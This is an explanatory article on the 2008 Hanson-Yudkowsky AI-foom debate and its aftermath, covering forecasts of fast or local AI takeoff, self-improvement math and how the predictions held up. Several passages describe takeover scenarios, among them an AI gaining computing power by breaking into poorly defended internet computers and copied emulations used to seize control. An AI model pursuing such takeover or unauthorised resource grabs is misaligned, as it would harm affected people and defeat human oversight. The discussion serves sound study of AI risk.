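# The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-foom debate of 2008: takeoff forecasts and attitudes to descendants with different values

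## What was the 2008 AI-foom debate?

The AI-foom debate was a long exchange of blog posts in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would go from being an obscure project to taking over the world before anyone else caught up. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious possibility and the main thing to prepare for. Hanson thought it was very unlikely, and expected machine intelligence to arrive through a competitive economy in which many firms and countries share the gains. The two debated again in person in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the whole exchange as a free e-book.

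"Foom", originally a sound effect, means a very fast rise in an AI's ability that comes from the AI improving itself. Yudkowsky wrote that a foom that took two years would serve his argument as well as one that took a week. "Takeoff" is a broader word for the period in which machine intelligence goes from weaker than people to far stronger, whether that takes weeks or decades. A takeoff is local if one project or machine pulls far ahead of the rest of the world combined, and broad if the gains spread across an economy. Speed and locality are separate matters. In June 2008 Hanson guessed that the next great economic transition would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to every month, but he doubted that any single team would pull far ahead of everyone else.

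### The two men and their blog

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had previously trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, where he worked on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In 2008 both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky afterwards moved to a new site, LessWrong, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias.

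Before the debate, Hanson had edited an online symposium, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, on the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that nobody can foresee events beyond the creation of smarter-than-human minds. Yudkowsky was on the list of invitees, as was the mathematician I. J. Good, who had first described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine clever enough to design machines designs a cleverer one, and so on. When Hanson wrote in 2008 as if the intelligence explosion were Yudkowsky's idea, Yudkowsky corrected him and credited Good.

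Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's opinions, cannot go on disagreeing. They therefore saw a lasting disagreement as a sign of a fault in someone's reasoning. This is why several of the posts are about disagreement itself, and why Yudkowsky told an audience in 2011 that his and Hanson's failure to agree was embarrassing.

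### From June to December 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints fifty-five posts as the body of the debate, twenty-seven by Hanson, twenty-five by Yudkowsky and three by guests. Two date from a short prelude in June 2008. On 20 June, Hanson described history as steady growth with a few rare jumps to faster growth, such as farming and industry. Three days later, Yudkowsky answered that a machine able to rewrite its own design would break that pattern. He offered the post as a "down payment" on a fuller case. Hanson replied the same day, and the exchange stopped there because both were about to travel.

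Hanson reopened the debate on 12 November with a parable about UberTool, an imaginary company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would persuade them to invest, and over the next few days asked why anyone who would not invest in UberTool should believe the same story about an AI.

In the fourth post, on 16 November, Hanson listed the conditions under which one competitor ends up far ahead of the rest, and called an innovation that lets this happen "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that he used the word differently, and that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title. In his usage, friendliness concerns terminal values, the things a mind wants for their own sake. A person who wants money to buy medicine for a sick child wants the money as a means, and probably wants the child's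 health for its own sake. A Friendly AI, with a capital F, is one built so that its terminal values are reliably good and stay so while it changes itself. Such an AI could be stronger than everyone else together and still be Friendly. Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence.

On 18 November Hanson wrote "Setting the Stage", a list of what the two agreed and disagreed about. He also tried to draw Yudkowsky out by summarising Yudkowsky's argument in a post titled "AI Go Foom". (The book dates that summary 10 November, which cannot be right, because it quotes the post of the 18th in its opening.) Yudkowsky replied with a different summary, apologised for its haste, and began a series of posts on the history of life, brains and technology. He meant these to build up to the case for foom.

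Other writers joined the debate on 22 November, when Hanson turned to the route to machine intelligence he thought most likely. This was whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software that could then be copied and sped up. Hanson called the emulations "bots" in his post, then proposed "ems" as a better name in the comments. Yudkowsky agreed, and the name stuck. Hanson described many rival teams selling ems in a market. The researcher Carl Shulman answered that a team with a lead could fill its computers with copies of a few loyal people and use them to seize control. He set out the economics of this in a guest post the same day and another soon after. James Miller, an economist, contributed a post predicting that the American and Chinese militaries would race to build ems and skimp on safety. Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like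 "crazy paranoid rants". The dispute matters for what came later because it shows that fear of a single winner did not depend on Yudkowsky's picture of a machine rewriting its own code.

A week later, on 29 November, Hanson warned that describing a technology as a war that one side must win can bring that war about. Yudkowsky replied with "Singletons Rule OK", which borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making entity at the top. An all-powerful AI would be a singleton, and so would a federal world government with its own army. Yudkowsky also imagined a galactic computer system in which an 80 percent vote of the population controls the master account. He was willing to defend some of these arrangements.

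The debate wound down in the second week of December without agreement. On the 10th Hanson wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument but that "there's just not much there". On the 11th Yudkowsky, with evident reluctance, published a list of his positions without the reasons for them. He feared that if an AI improved itself clumsily, each change would make it more capable, but some would also alter its goals. The list calls this "value drift".

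Human values also drift, usually from one generation to the next. In many past societies respectable people owned slaves without shame, while their descendants regard slavery as an atrocity. A slaveholder shown the future might well have thought that his great-grandchildren had lost their sense of rank and order. Almost everyone alive now would call the change an improvement, and Yudkowsky cited it as one on 12 December, in a post urging readers to have their bodies frozen at death in the hope of later revival. Hanson had urged the same thing that day in a post titled "We Agree: Get Froze". Yudkowsky wrote the last post of the debate proper on 15 December, answering the charge that he wanted to take over the world.

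### Jane Street and the e-book

On 29 June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated privately for about ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The moderator said they had also debated what the motion should be, and Yudkowsky admitted at the start that he had forgotten its exact wording. According to Hanson's report a few days later, the motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion, compared with those in the farming and industrial revolutions, "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

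The audience voted on paper before and after.

| | For the motion (Yudkowsky) | Against (Hanson) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 40 |
| After | 32 | 33 |

Hanson called this a "win" but added that it probably showed little about him, since people who defend unusual views usually gain in such debates. The result is also weak evidence on the question they debated, because Yudkowsky lost thirteen supporters and Hanson seven, and twenty fewer people voted the second time. The moderator assumed the missing voters had become undecided. In the discussion under *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a LessWrong copy of Hanson's report, one reader pointed out that anyone who left early would also have gone uncounted. Another, who had needed at least twenty hours to read the 2008 posts, doubted that ninety minutes was enough.

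The e-book came two years later. It contains the posts, the Jane Street transcript, two later statements by Hanson, a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky, and a long summary by the writer Kaj Sotala. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a short guide to the material, Luke Muehlhauser asked Sotala for the summary in the spring of 2012, when he headed the institute that employed Yudkowsky. The institute also published the book, but this does not seem to have disadvantaged Hanson, whose posts outnumber Yudkowsky's and whose restatement of February 2013 is included. The editors made small changes, such as retitling Yudkowsky's post of 23 June 2008 from "Optimization and the Singularity" to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". They kept only the comments by the debaters and their guests, with links to the rest.

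The economist Bryan Caplan, announcing the book on Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in many places. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible in the first place.

### What each man took to be at issue

Hanson's list of 18 November comes closest to an agreed agenda for the debate. He wrote that both men expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact and risk, thought it more likely than not within a century, and wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. They differed modestly over whether ems or hand-written AI would come first, with Hanson betting on ems. They differed most over the chance that one hand-written AI would jump suddenly, and without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above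 10 percent.

The second figure was Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky, whose own probability seems to have been at least that high. At Jane Street Yudkowsky said there was "very strong reason to believe" that an intelligence explosion would be local. Hanson thought they disagreed because they used different methods. He relied on concepts that economists had tested over decades of studying growth, and complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few others had tried. In a comment on the final post, Hanson approved of Yudkowsky's planning for a takeover by AI, and objected only that if too many people overrated the danger, other important futures would be neglected. He said much the same at Jane Street: "My only dispute is the perceptions of probability."

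Yudkowsky agreed that the forecast was in dispute, and at Jane Street he said it came down to whether the next great change would look more like the rise of human intelligence, in which one species left all the others behind, or more like the Industrial Revolution. The forecast mattered to him because if one machine gets that far ahead, its terminal values decide what happens to everyone else, and he expected that an AI whose builders had only a shallow understanding would end up with bad ones. He concluded that somebody has to solve the problem of Friendly AI before the takeoff starts.

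On Hanson's account, this was a disagreement about probabilities, which better evidence should in principle have ended. The posts suggest that he and Yudkowsky may also have differed over how much is lost if the minds that come after us stop valuing what we value. On 9 December, after Hanson remarked in passing that the beliefs and values of our successors should go on changing, Yudkowsky observed that he did not seem very upset about it, and asked whether there was any change in values he would refuse to accept. That question is about what to want from the future, so it would remain even if the two men agreed on every date and growth rate. Aumann's theorem concerns beliefs about facts, and does not imply that two people should converge on what they care about.

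## Why did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about a fast, local takeoff?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how inventions accumulate. Hanson thought that ability grows through a great many small improvements, which other people copy, so nobody stays far ahead for long. Yudkowsky thought that if a mind could redesign itself, each improvement would make the next one easier, and its rivals would gain hardly anything. In the exchange they republished in 2013, Hanson drew most of his evidence from firms and economies, and Yudkowsky from evolution and the human brain.

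### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool relies on the fact that people use tools to make better tools. Sometimes tools improve each other, as when better chips allow better design software, which allows better chips. When this cycle is short and each step brings a large gain, the tools can improve very fast, but Hanson observed that such bursts usually end soon. He counted at most three in human history that were strong and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Anyone who bet on UberTool or forecast a foom would have to explain why the next burst should continue when nearly all the others had stopped.

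Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team think better and so build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If UberTool's plan could work for anyone, it should have worked for Engelbart's team, which understood what computers could do earlier than almost everyone else and spent years improving its own tools. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped it much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

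Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but gave a different reason. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of writing consists of fighting the typewriter, then a word processor that he expected to make people 20 percent more productive would make them only 2 percent more productive, because the hard part happens in brain circuits that software cannot access. Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders for its chips and electricity. If a team produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by half a percent. Yudkowsky added that the outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

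Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. It does count against any forecast that rests only on people using tools to improve tools, but Yudkowsky's forecast was about a tool that does the thinking itself.

### Growth jumps and leaking ideas

Hanson's broader evidence was the record of growth since the first animals. He counted perhaps four jumps to a faster rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. To judge how local a takeoff might be, he looked at how far the winners of each jump pulled ahead. Humans left chimpanzees behind completely, but the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads. Britain's dominance after the Industrial Revolution did not prevent other countries from industrialising.

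Hanson attributed the difference to how easily innovations spread. One species cannot copy another's genes, so chimpanzees had no way to get the better brains our ancestors evolved, whereas people can copy a neighbour's plough or steam engine. He therefore expected the next jump to be worldwide, unless the barriers to copying turned out to be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than like those among farmers or factory owners. Much of the debate was about which kind of barrier would apply to AI.

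Yudkowsky had a general objection to projecting the growth record forward. He compared it with Moore's law, the trend by which the power of computer chips doubles every couple of years. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed, and he saw no reason for the doubling time to stay the same if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering. He asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth jumps failed to continue, and Hanson gave that a chance of between a quarter and a half. Hanson therefore did not treat the pattern as a law. But a break in the trend would not by itself put one project ahead of everyone else, so his estimate of less than 1 percent for a sudden takeover by one hand-written AI must have rested mainly on leaks.

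The two also argued over whether history supported Yudkowsky's view that the most important inventions are those that improve the process of invention itself. His examples were sex, which did this for evolution, and writing and science, which did it for human thought. Hanson thought that perhaps two of five dramatic events in the history of early life fitted this view. He also found it implausible that writing caused the growth that came with farming, since few farmers could read and what people wrote did little for crops. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict the timing of growth jumps. He argued that a better wolf may replace the old wolf without increasing the number of wolves, so population size is a poor measure of how fast evolution is finding better designs.

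This reply is reasonable, but as Hanson complained, it leaves little in the theory that anyone could check. His rule was to test a concept on familiar cases before applying it to remote ones. Yudkowsky asked how anybody could have followed that rule before humans existed and still foreseen what humans would do. Hanson admitted that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

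### Architecture and content

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. A mind's architecture is its few basic design features, such as how it stores memories or learns from examples. Its content is all the particular knowledge and skills it has. If ability depends mostly on architecture, one team with a brilliant design could leap ahead, but if it depends mostly on content, a new design starts out nearly ignorant and has to acquire what the rest of the world already knows.

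Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb, including rules for changing its rules, some of which could change themselves. It won a championship in the space-war game Traveller without having played a human before, but eventually its changes to itself stopped producing further useful changes. Yudkowsky concluded that Eurisko lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that lets a mind skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and began Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's view plausible, and pointed out that Yudkowsky admired the program while ignoring its author's explanation of why it stalled.

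Yudkowsky thought that Cyc held almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in such a system with a random string to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would lose nearly everything. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. He argued that content is useless to a mind without the architecture to absorb it. The example does not show that architecture is enough, however, and neither man could point to a system that had succeeded by the route he favoured. Eurisko had stalled, and Hanson conceded that Cyc gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

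Hanson returned to the subject in 2010 with a parable about New York. The land around the city was worth about 5.5 trillion dollars in 2002, mostly because of how people had organised themselves there, but nobody has a deep theory of how cities work. Hanson imagined geniuses discovering such a theory, building a perfect city and using the profits to conquer the world. He didn't expect anyone to discover one, because a good city comes from getting many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

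In "Wrapping Up", one of his last posts of 2008, Hanson imagined a chain of twenty deep insights, each of which doubled an AI's ability and so made it just able to find the next. The whole chain would multiply the AI's ability only about a millionfold. This figure already includes the feedback from each insight leading to the next, so the total depends on how many insights there are to find and how much each one multiplies the AI's ability. Hanson chose the number of insights and the doubling for illustration, and a chain of forty would give a factor of about a trillion.

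Hanson has kept to this view of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that foom was possible but that many people still overestimated its probability. He pointed out that citations are distributed among academic papers in much the same way in every field, and that the most-cited papers get only a modest share of the total. He also mentioned that the speed or efficiency of the best locomotive had risen fairly smoothly over time. Citations are indirect evidence, because they measure how much attention a paper gets, not how much it adds to what people can do. The locomotive is a closer comparison, but locomotives don't improve their own design, as Yudkowsky expected AI to do.

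### The step from chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main historical example was the evolution of humans, a case in which Hanson agreed that the winners had taken nearly everything. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA and diverged only a few million years ago. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same large-scale anatomy. Yet humans build spacecraft, and chimpanzees cannot help at all.

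He argued from this that better minds do not get rapidly harder to find. If each gain in intelligence had required ten times as much searching as the one before, human brains would have taken vastly longer to evolve than chimpanzee brains. They did not, and they did not need a thousand times as much tissue either. Natural selection achieved this without foresight, by trying only small changes to what already existed. Yudkowsky inferred that an engineer who understood minds should do at least as well, and that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

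Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to show that selection has no diminishing returns. Evolution has also followed this course only once that we know of, under conditions quite unlike those of an AI laboratory. Yudkowsky himself called the case for a threshold in general intelligence only a light suggestion, since many separate changes can accumulate over a few million years.

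He also thought the human brain had obvious flaws that a designer could avoid. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. If the brain must recognise a face in half a second, it has time for fewer than about a hundred steps in sequence, and Yudkowsky suspected that much of its parallelism compensates for this slowness. People also cannot inspect or rewrite their own neural circuits. Someone who finds a better way to remember things can teach the technique to others, but an AI could change its own memory directly and use the improved version for all its later work, including the next improvement.

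Yudkowsky expected sudden gains from hardware as well. He described an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then gains thousands of times as much computing power within minutes, by breaking into poorly defended computers across the internet or renting a much larger cluster. By comparison, human ancestors took about five million years to increase their brain size fivefold.

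### What recursion does to growth

Yudkowsky called a process recursive when it improves the thing that carries it out. He illustrated this with a bond that pays ten dollars a year. If the owner spends the money, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt. This is a case of a quantity that depends on time alone, which he wrote as y = F(t). If the owner puts every payment into more bonds, the growth rate, dy/dt, depends on how much there is already, so the equation becomes dy/dt = F(y). For the bond, that is dy/dt = my, and the solution is compound interest, y = e^(mt).

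A variation on Moore's law gives an example of explosive growth. Suppose human researchers double the speed of chips every eighteen months, until researchers who run on those chips replace them. The first doubling after that still takes eighteen months, but the new researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. In symbols, dy/dt = y², where y is chip speed relative to its starting level, because chip speed grows in proportion both to its present level and to the speed of the researchers, and the two are now equal. With time measured in units of three years, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which passes every finite value before t reaches 1.

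Yudkowsky said that he did not mean equations that grow to infinity literally. In the 1990s he had asked what happens when computers do the research on computers. By 2008 he thought the question was naive as a description of progress, but it still illustrated why he expected this feedback to make the future unlike the past.

Yudkowsky used an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, as an example of self-improvement that levels off. Running the compiler on itself might make it 20 percent faster. It could then search a little further for improvements in the same time, bringing the total gain to 24 percent, then 24.8, but never past 25, because each improvement leads to another only a fifth as large.

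Yudkowsky borrowed the letter k for this ratio from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of other atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago finished the 57th layer of a pile of uranium and graphite, and k reached 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes, but if k had been only slightly lower, at 0.9994, it would have died away. Yudkowsky expected that an AI's self-improvements would likewise either die out or accelerate rapidly, and that growth at a steady pace convenient for humans would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

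The chip example shows how exact that law has to be. Suppose each doubling of speed is harder than the last. If the difficulty also doubles each time, the faster researchers just keep pace, and every doubling takes eighteen months. If it quadruples, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the first six take almost a century. Growth can therefore stay steady for ever only if the difficulty exactly doubles each time, but small departures matter less over a limited range. A thousandfold gain takes about fifteen years if the difficulty doubles each time, about twelve if it rises by a factor of 1.9, and about nineteen if it rises by a factor of 2.1. So Yudkowsky's dilemma is strong for growth across a huge range and much weaker for the first thousandfold.

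Hanson objected that economies are already full of such loops. More people produce more inventions, which help feed more people, and cheaper transport allows larger factories, which make transport cheaper. The result is usually still steady exponential growth. Anyone can pick two things that speed each other up, leave out whatever slows them down, and get a curve that rises to infinity. He compared Yudkowsky to a start-up that sorts possible sales forecasts into slow and explosive ones, then asks for money because the explosive ones are so profitable. Yudkowsky replied that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do grow explosively. These examples show only that such growth can happen, which Hanson had not denied.

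### Would rivals keep up?

Recursion by itself does not make a takeoff local. If the researchers in the chip example worked for fifty competing firms that all read each other's papers, the whole industry would speed up together. Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that one machine would pull ahead, which he gave on 3 December in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality".

Yudkowsky started from the AI programs of his day, which shared almost nothing they had learned. Programmers could buy a database of chess games, but not an understanding of chess to plug into a new program. Even two copies of the same program that saw an apple for the first time would store what they learned in different internal forms, and exchanging thoughts between programs with different architectures would be harder still. An improvement to one program's code would also be of little use to a program with different code.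 Each AI would therefore have to do most of its own thinking, and would keep most of the benefit. This was a fair description of AI in 2008, but the forecast depended on the field staying divided among incompatible designs.

A short lead matters more if the leader can do a lot before its competitors catch up. Hanson, discussing whole-brain emulation, found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead of its closest competitors, which reassured him. But a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person does about 27 years of thinking in a day. Yudkowsky argued that in a scenario with emulated researchers and advanced nanotechnology, a lead of one day could be enough, because the researchers would use it to make themselves faster.

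Hanson asked why, in a society with several AIs, an innovation by one would not soon spread to the rest, and why an unfriendly AI would not use its innovations for trade instead of war. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs shared everything with one another, humans could not install the improvements in their own brains and might be shut out of the new economy altogether. So he thought a broad takeoff among machines could also end badly for people. The outcome depends on the machines' values and the laws they live under, as well as on how fast any of them improves.

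### How much growth a takeover needs

In "What Core Argument?" (10 December), Hanson tried to quantify Yudkowsky's prediction. He guessed that an AI would have to increase its ability by more than twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10²⁰) to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He understood Yudkowsky to expect this within about a week. No growth economist, and hardly any AI researcher, would forecast anything like it.

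Hanson's guess of twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, so an AI that improved that much in a week would have to double its ability every two and a half hours. The guess looks high. A team of ten people was roughly one part in a billion of the world's population in 2008, so a project that started with a team's worth of ability would need only about nine orders of magnitude to match everybody else. Hanson's figure makes sense only if the AI starts out far weaker than its builders or ends up far stronger than the world. There is also no agreed unit for measuring ability.

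Yudkowsky dropped the one-week figure in the list of positions he posted the next day. A processor of the time could perform about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this whole range narrow, so a foom lasting two years fit his argument as well as one lasting a week. Two years would give governments and rivals more time to notice and react, but he did not think they would necessarily be able to catch up.

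Spread over two years, Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude require a doubling about every eleven days. In June, Hanson himself had forecast that the whole world economy would double every week to every month. The comparison is loose because ability and economic output are different things, but it suggests that he found very fast growth believable and doubted that one project would do the growing while everyone else stood still.

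### The arguments of 2011

After the live debate at Jane Street, Hanson wrote "Debating Yudkowsky", which narrows the dispute to one question: how large and powerful are the insights into the general architecture of thinking that nobody has yet discovered? If a few of them are very powerful, a team that finds one might build an AI that finds the next before anyone else does. Hanson pointed out that fast hardware and self-modifying code do not count, because every competing team would have them. He listed six reasons that Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful insights:

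- People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests a common factor behind ability.
- People make many systematic mistakes in reasoning.
- Humans have completely dominated their chimpanzee relatives.
- Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society.
- People invented science, which then brought progress in many different fields.
- Researchers who work on general AI concentrate on architecture and share little content.

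Hanson thought that the common factor in ability might come from brain chemistry, or from able people having children together, and saw little reason to believe that clever people have a design feature that others lack. Mistakes in reasoning may result from thinking quickly and with little effort. He explained human dominance by culture. Once our ancestors had language and free hands, they could accumulate what others had learned, while chimpanzees never had enough of this ability to benefit from it. This is a serious rival explanation, because it accounts for sudden, lopsided dominance without a great change in brain design. However, the first species to cross such a threshold still wins, and Yudkowsky could ask whether AI has thresholds of its own. The habits of AI researchers are weaker evidence, since people who believe in general architectures are the most likely to choose that work.

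He then gave five reasons for the opposite view. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small advances, and that the rare broad advances need many small ones to support them. Humans, farming and industry each raised the rate of growth when they arrived, without an immediate leap in the population that the world could support, and Hanson thought that each had done so by helping innovations to spread. Older AI researchers commonly said that new architectures rearrange old ones. Lenat, who wrote the program whose design Yudkowsky most admired, had decided that content was the obstacle. Finally, most successes in AI had come from using cheaper hardware to push old methods harder, or from combining many small contributions, as IBM did with Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February.

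The point about hardware does not clearly favour Hanson. If old methods improve with more computing power, a project can get ahead without new insight by buying more computers than anyone else. Hanson would presumably answer that computers are for sale to everyone, but a very large cluster costs more than most competitors can afford.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky set out his fullest case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 technical report at the end of the e-book. He recast the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. If an AI uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much extra thinking does it gain, and is that enough for another round at least as large? Economists ask the same question about money. Growth sustains itself if each unit of effort returns more than one unit, and dies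 down if it returns less.

Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so natural selection enlarges a brain only when the benefits of the extra tissue outweigh this demand. Yudkowsky thought the rapid growth of brains in the human line suggested that better "software" had made additional brain matter more valuable. He thought adding more scientists helped much less, because people communicate slowly and cannot combine their knowledge in one head, so a single larger mind might gain far more than a larger crowd. He also considered the objection that our existence does not show that human intelligence was easy to evolve, since nobody would be here to ask the question if it had not evolved.

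In the report, Yudkowsky also answers Hanson's appeal to past growth, using the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in old data can break down when somebody changes the conditions that produced it. For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, but that is no reason to dismiss its guards. Similarly, two centuries of steady growth under human researchers may be a poor guide to growth under researchers who can redesign themselves. Lucas's warning is a reason to distrust the old pattern, but someone who rejects Hanson's forecast because of it still has to work out how large the returns would be.

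Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curves it believed in, showing how much ability a given investment buys, and then check which of them were already inconsistent with the historical record. He did not claim to have done this. It would have answered Hanson's old complaint that the theory of foom was not connected to data. It would also have forced Hanson to say which returns he thought impossible and which merely unlikely.

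Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he might change his mind if he saw examples of single large innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance. He said that evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains would particularly influence him. As far as he knew, research instead pointed to several modest changes in the brain that had made language and culture possible.

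## How have the two men's forecasts fared since 2008?

So far Yudkowsky has been more accurate about which kind of machine intelligence would come first, while Hanson has been more accurate about how people would build it and how closely rival groups would keep pace. The forecast that mattered most to both men is still unresolved, because no laboratory has reported an AI that develops its successors without people.

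The two men agreed on no measurements for checking their forecasts, so scoring them means finding the predictions in an e-book of some 700 pages. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong review, scored each prediction by which man's view would have left a believer more surprised by the fifteen years after the debate. Hanson came out slightly ahead, though several commenters disputed the scoring. The table shows where the forecasts stood in December 2026.

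| Forecast | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which comes first? | Ems, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Is hand-entered knowledge useful? | Promising | Nearly worthless | Yudkowsky |
| What makes an AI capable? | Many small advances, much content, cheap hardware | About ten deep insights, or fewer | Hanson on data and hardware, Yudkowsky on simple designs |
| How far ahead is the leader? | Slightly | Further than the rest of the world combined | Hanson |
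| How long does takeoff last? | A few years at most, across the whole economy | Anything from hours to two years, in one place | Undecided |

### Ems and Cyc

Hanson's bet on ems, human brains run as software, looks lost. Nobody has made one, while programs that learn from data now write code and help with research. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander thought this probably made Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. But both men had given wide ranges of dates, and Hanson's main argument was about how quickly innovations leak to competitors, which applies to AI as much as to ems. Alexander added that the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones.

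The forecasts about Cyc, Lenat's hand-entered database, are easier to judge. In 2008 Hanson expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. The strongest systems do not need it. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might hold too little knowledge or the wrong kind. Yudkowsky, who had called most of it "bogus", was right. But he did not foresee what would succeed instead, since in 2008 he was dismissive of large, simple neural networks.

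### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google owns, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned from games between human experts, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side. The program played better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. One laboratory had managed this with a single neural network, without buying specialised parts from a market of suppliers. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without improving their own designs. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against progress this fast.

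Hanson had already answered a similar claim about Go in *How Different AGI Software*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He accepted that a single innovation can make a big difference to one product, but still thought such cases were rare. In his reply to the 2017 essay, he compared AlphaGo Zero to methods for sorting lists, another simple general tool that beats people at particular tasks. He expected researchers to find more such tools, but thought broad ability would still require complicated combinations of them. He agreed that neither view was easy to disprove, and said the best evidence would be how complicated the strongest broad systems turn out to be.

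Go is a weak test of their dispute because, unlike most jobs, it has exact rules and a program can practise it millions of times without risk. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people had still taken centuries to learn it. AlphaGo Zero therefore showed that a good design can replace human knowledge in a narrow field, but not whether it can do so across an economy. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo departed from perfectly smooth progress, but no more than other advances in the previous seventy years of computing.

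### Simple designs, vast data

Hanson's test became possible with language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and then receive further training on particular tasks. Most of them use one fairly simple design, the transformer, for tasks as different as writing code and answering questions about chemistry. This shared design favours Yudkowsky. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the position he had argued to Hanson. He was unpleasantly surprised that such simple designs produced such general ability.

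Yudkowsky also said that Hanson had not thought something like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, should exist. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a brain area for car design. The LessWrong reviewer searched the e-book for this argument but did not find it. The book does contain a related claim by Yudkowsky, that a machine able to replace a human in biology research could also learn many other jobs. The breadth of language models fits that claim well.

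But these models owe much of their breadth to human writing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written, and Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists more contributors for the data than for the architecture. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which came after its Go programs, also started by learning from human matches. Hanson was therefore right that content matters, but wrong about how AI systems would acquire it. He had expected a newcomer to start out ignorant, but a new model can learn from what people have already written.

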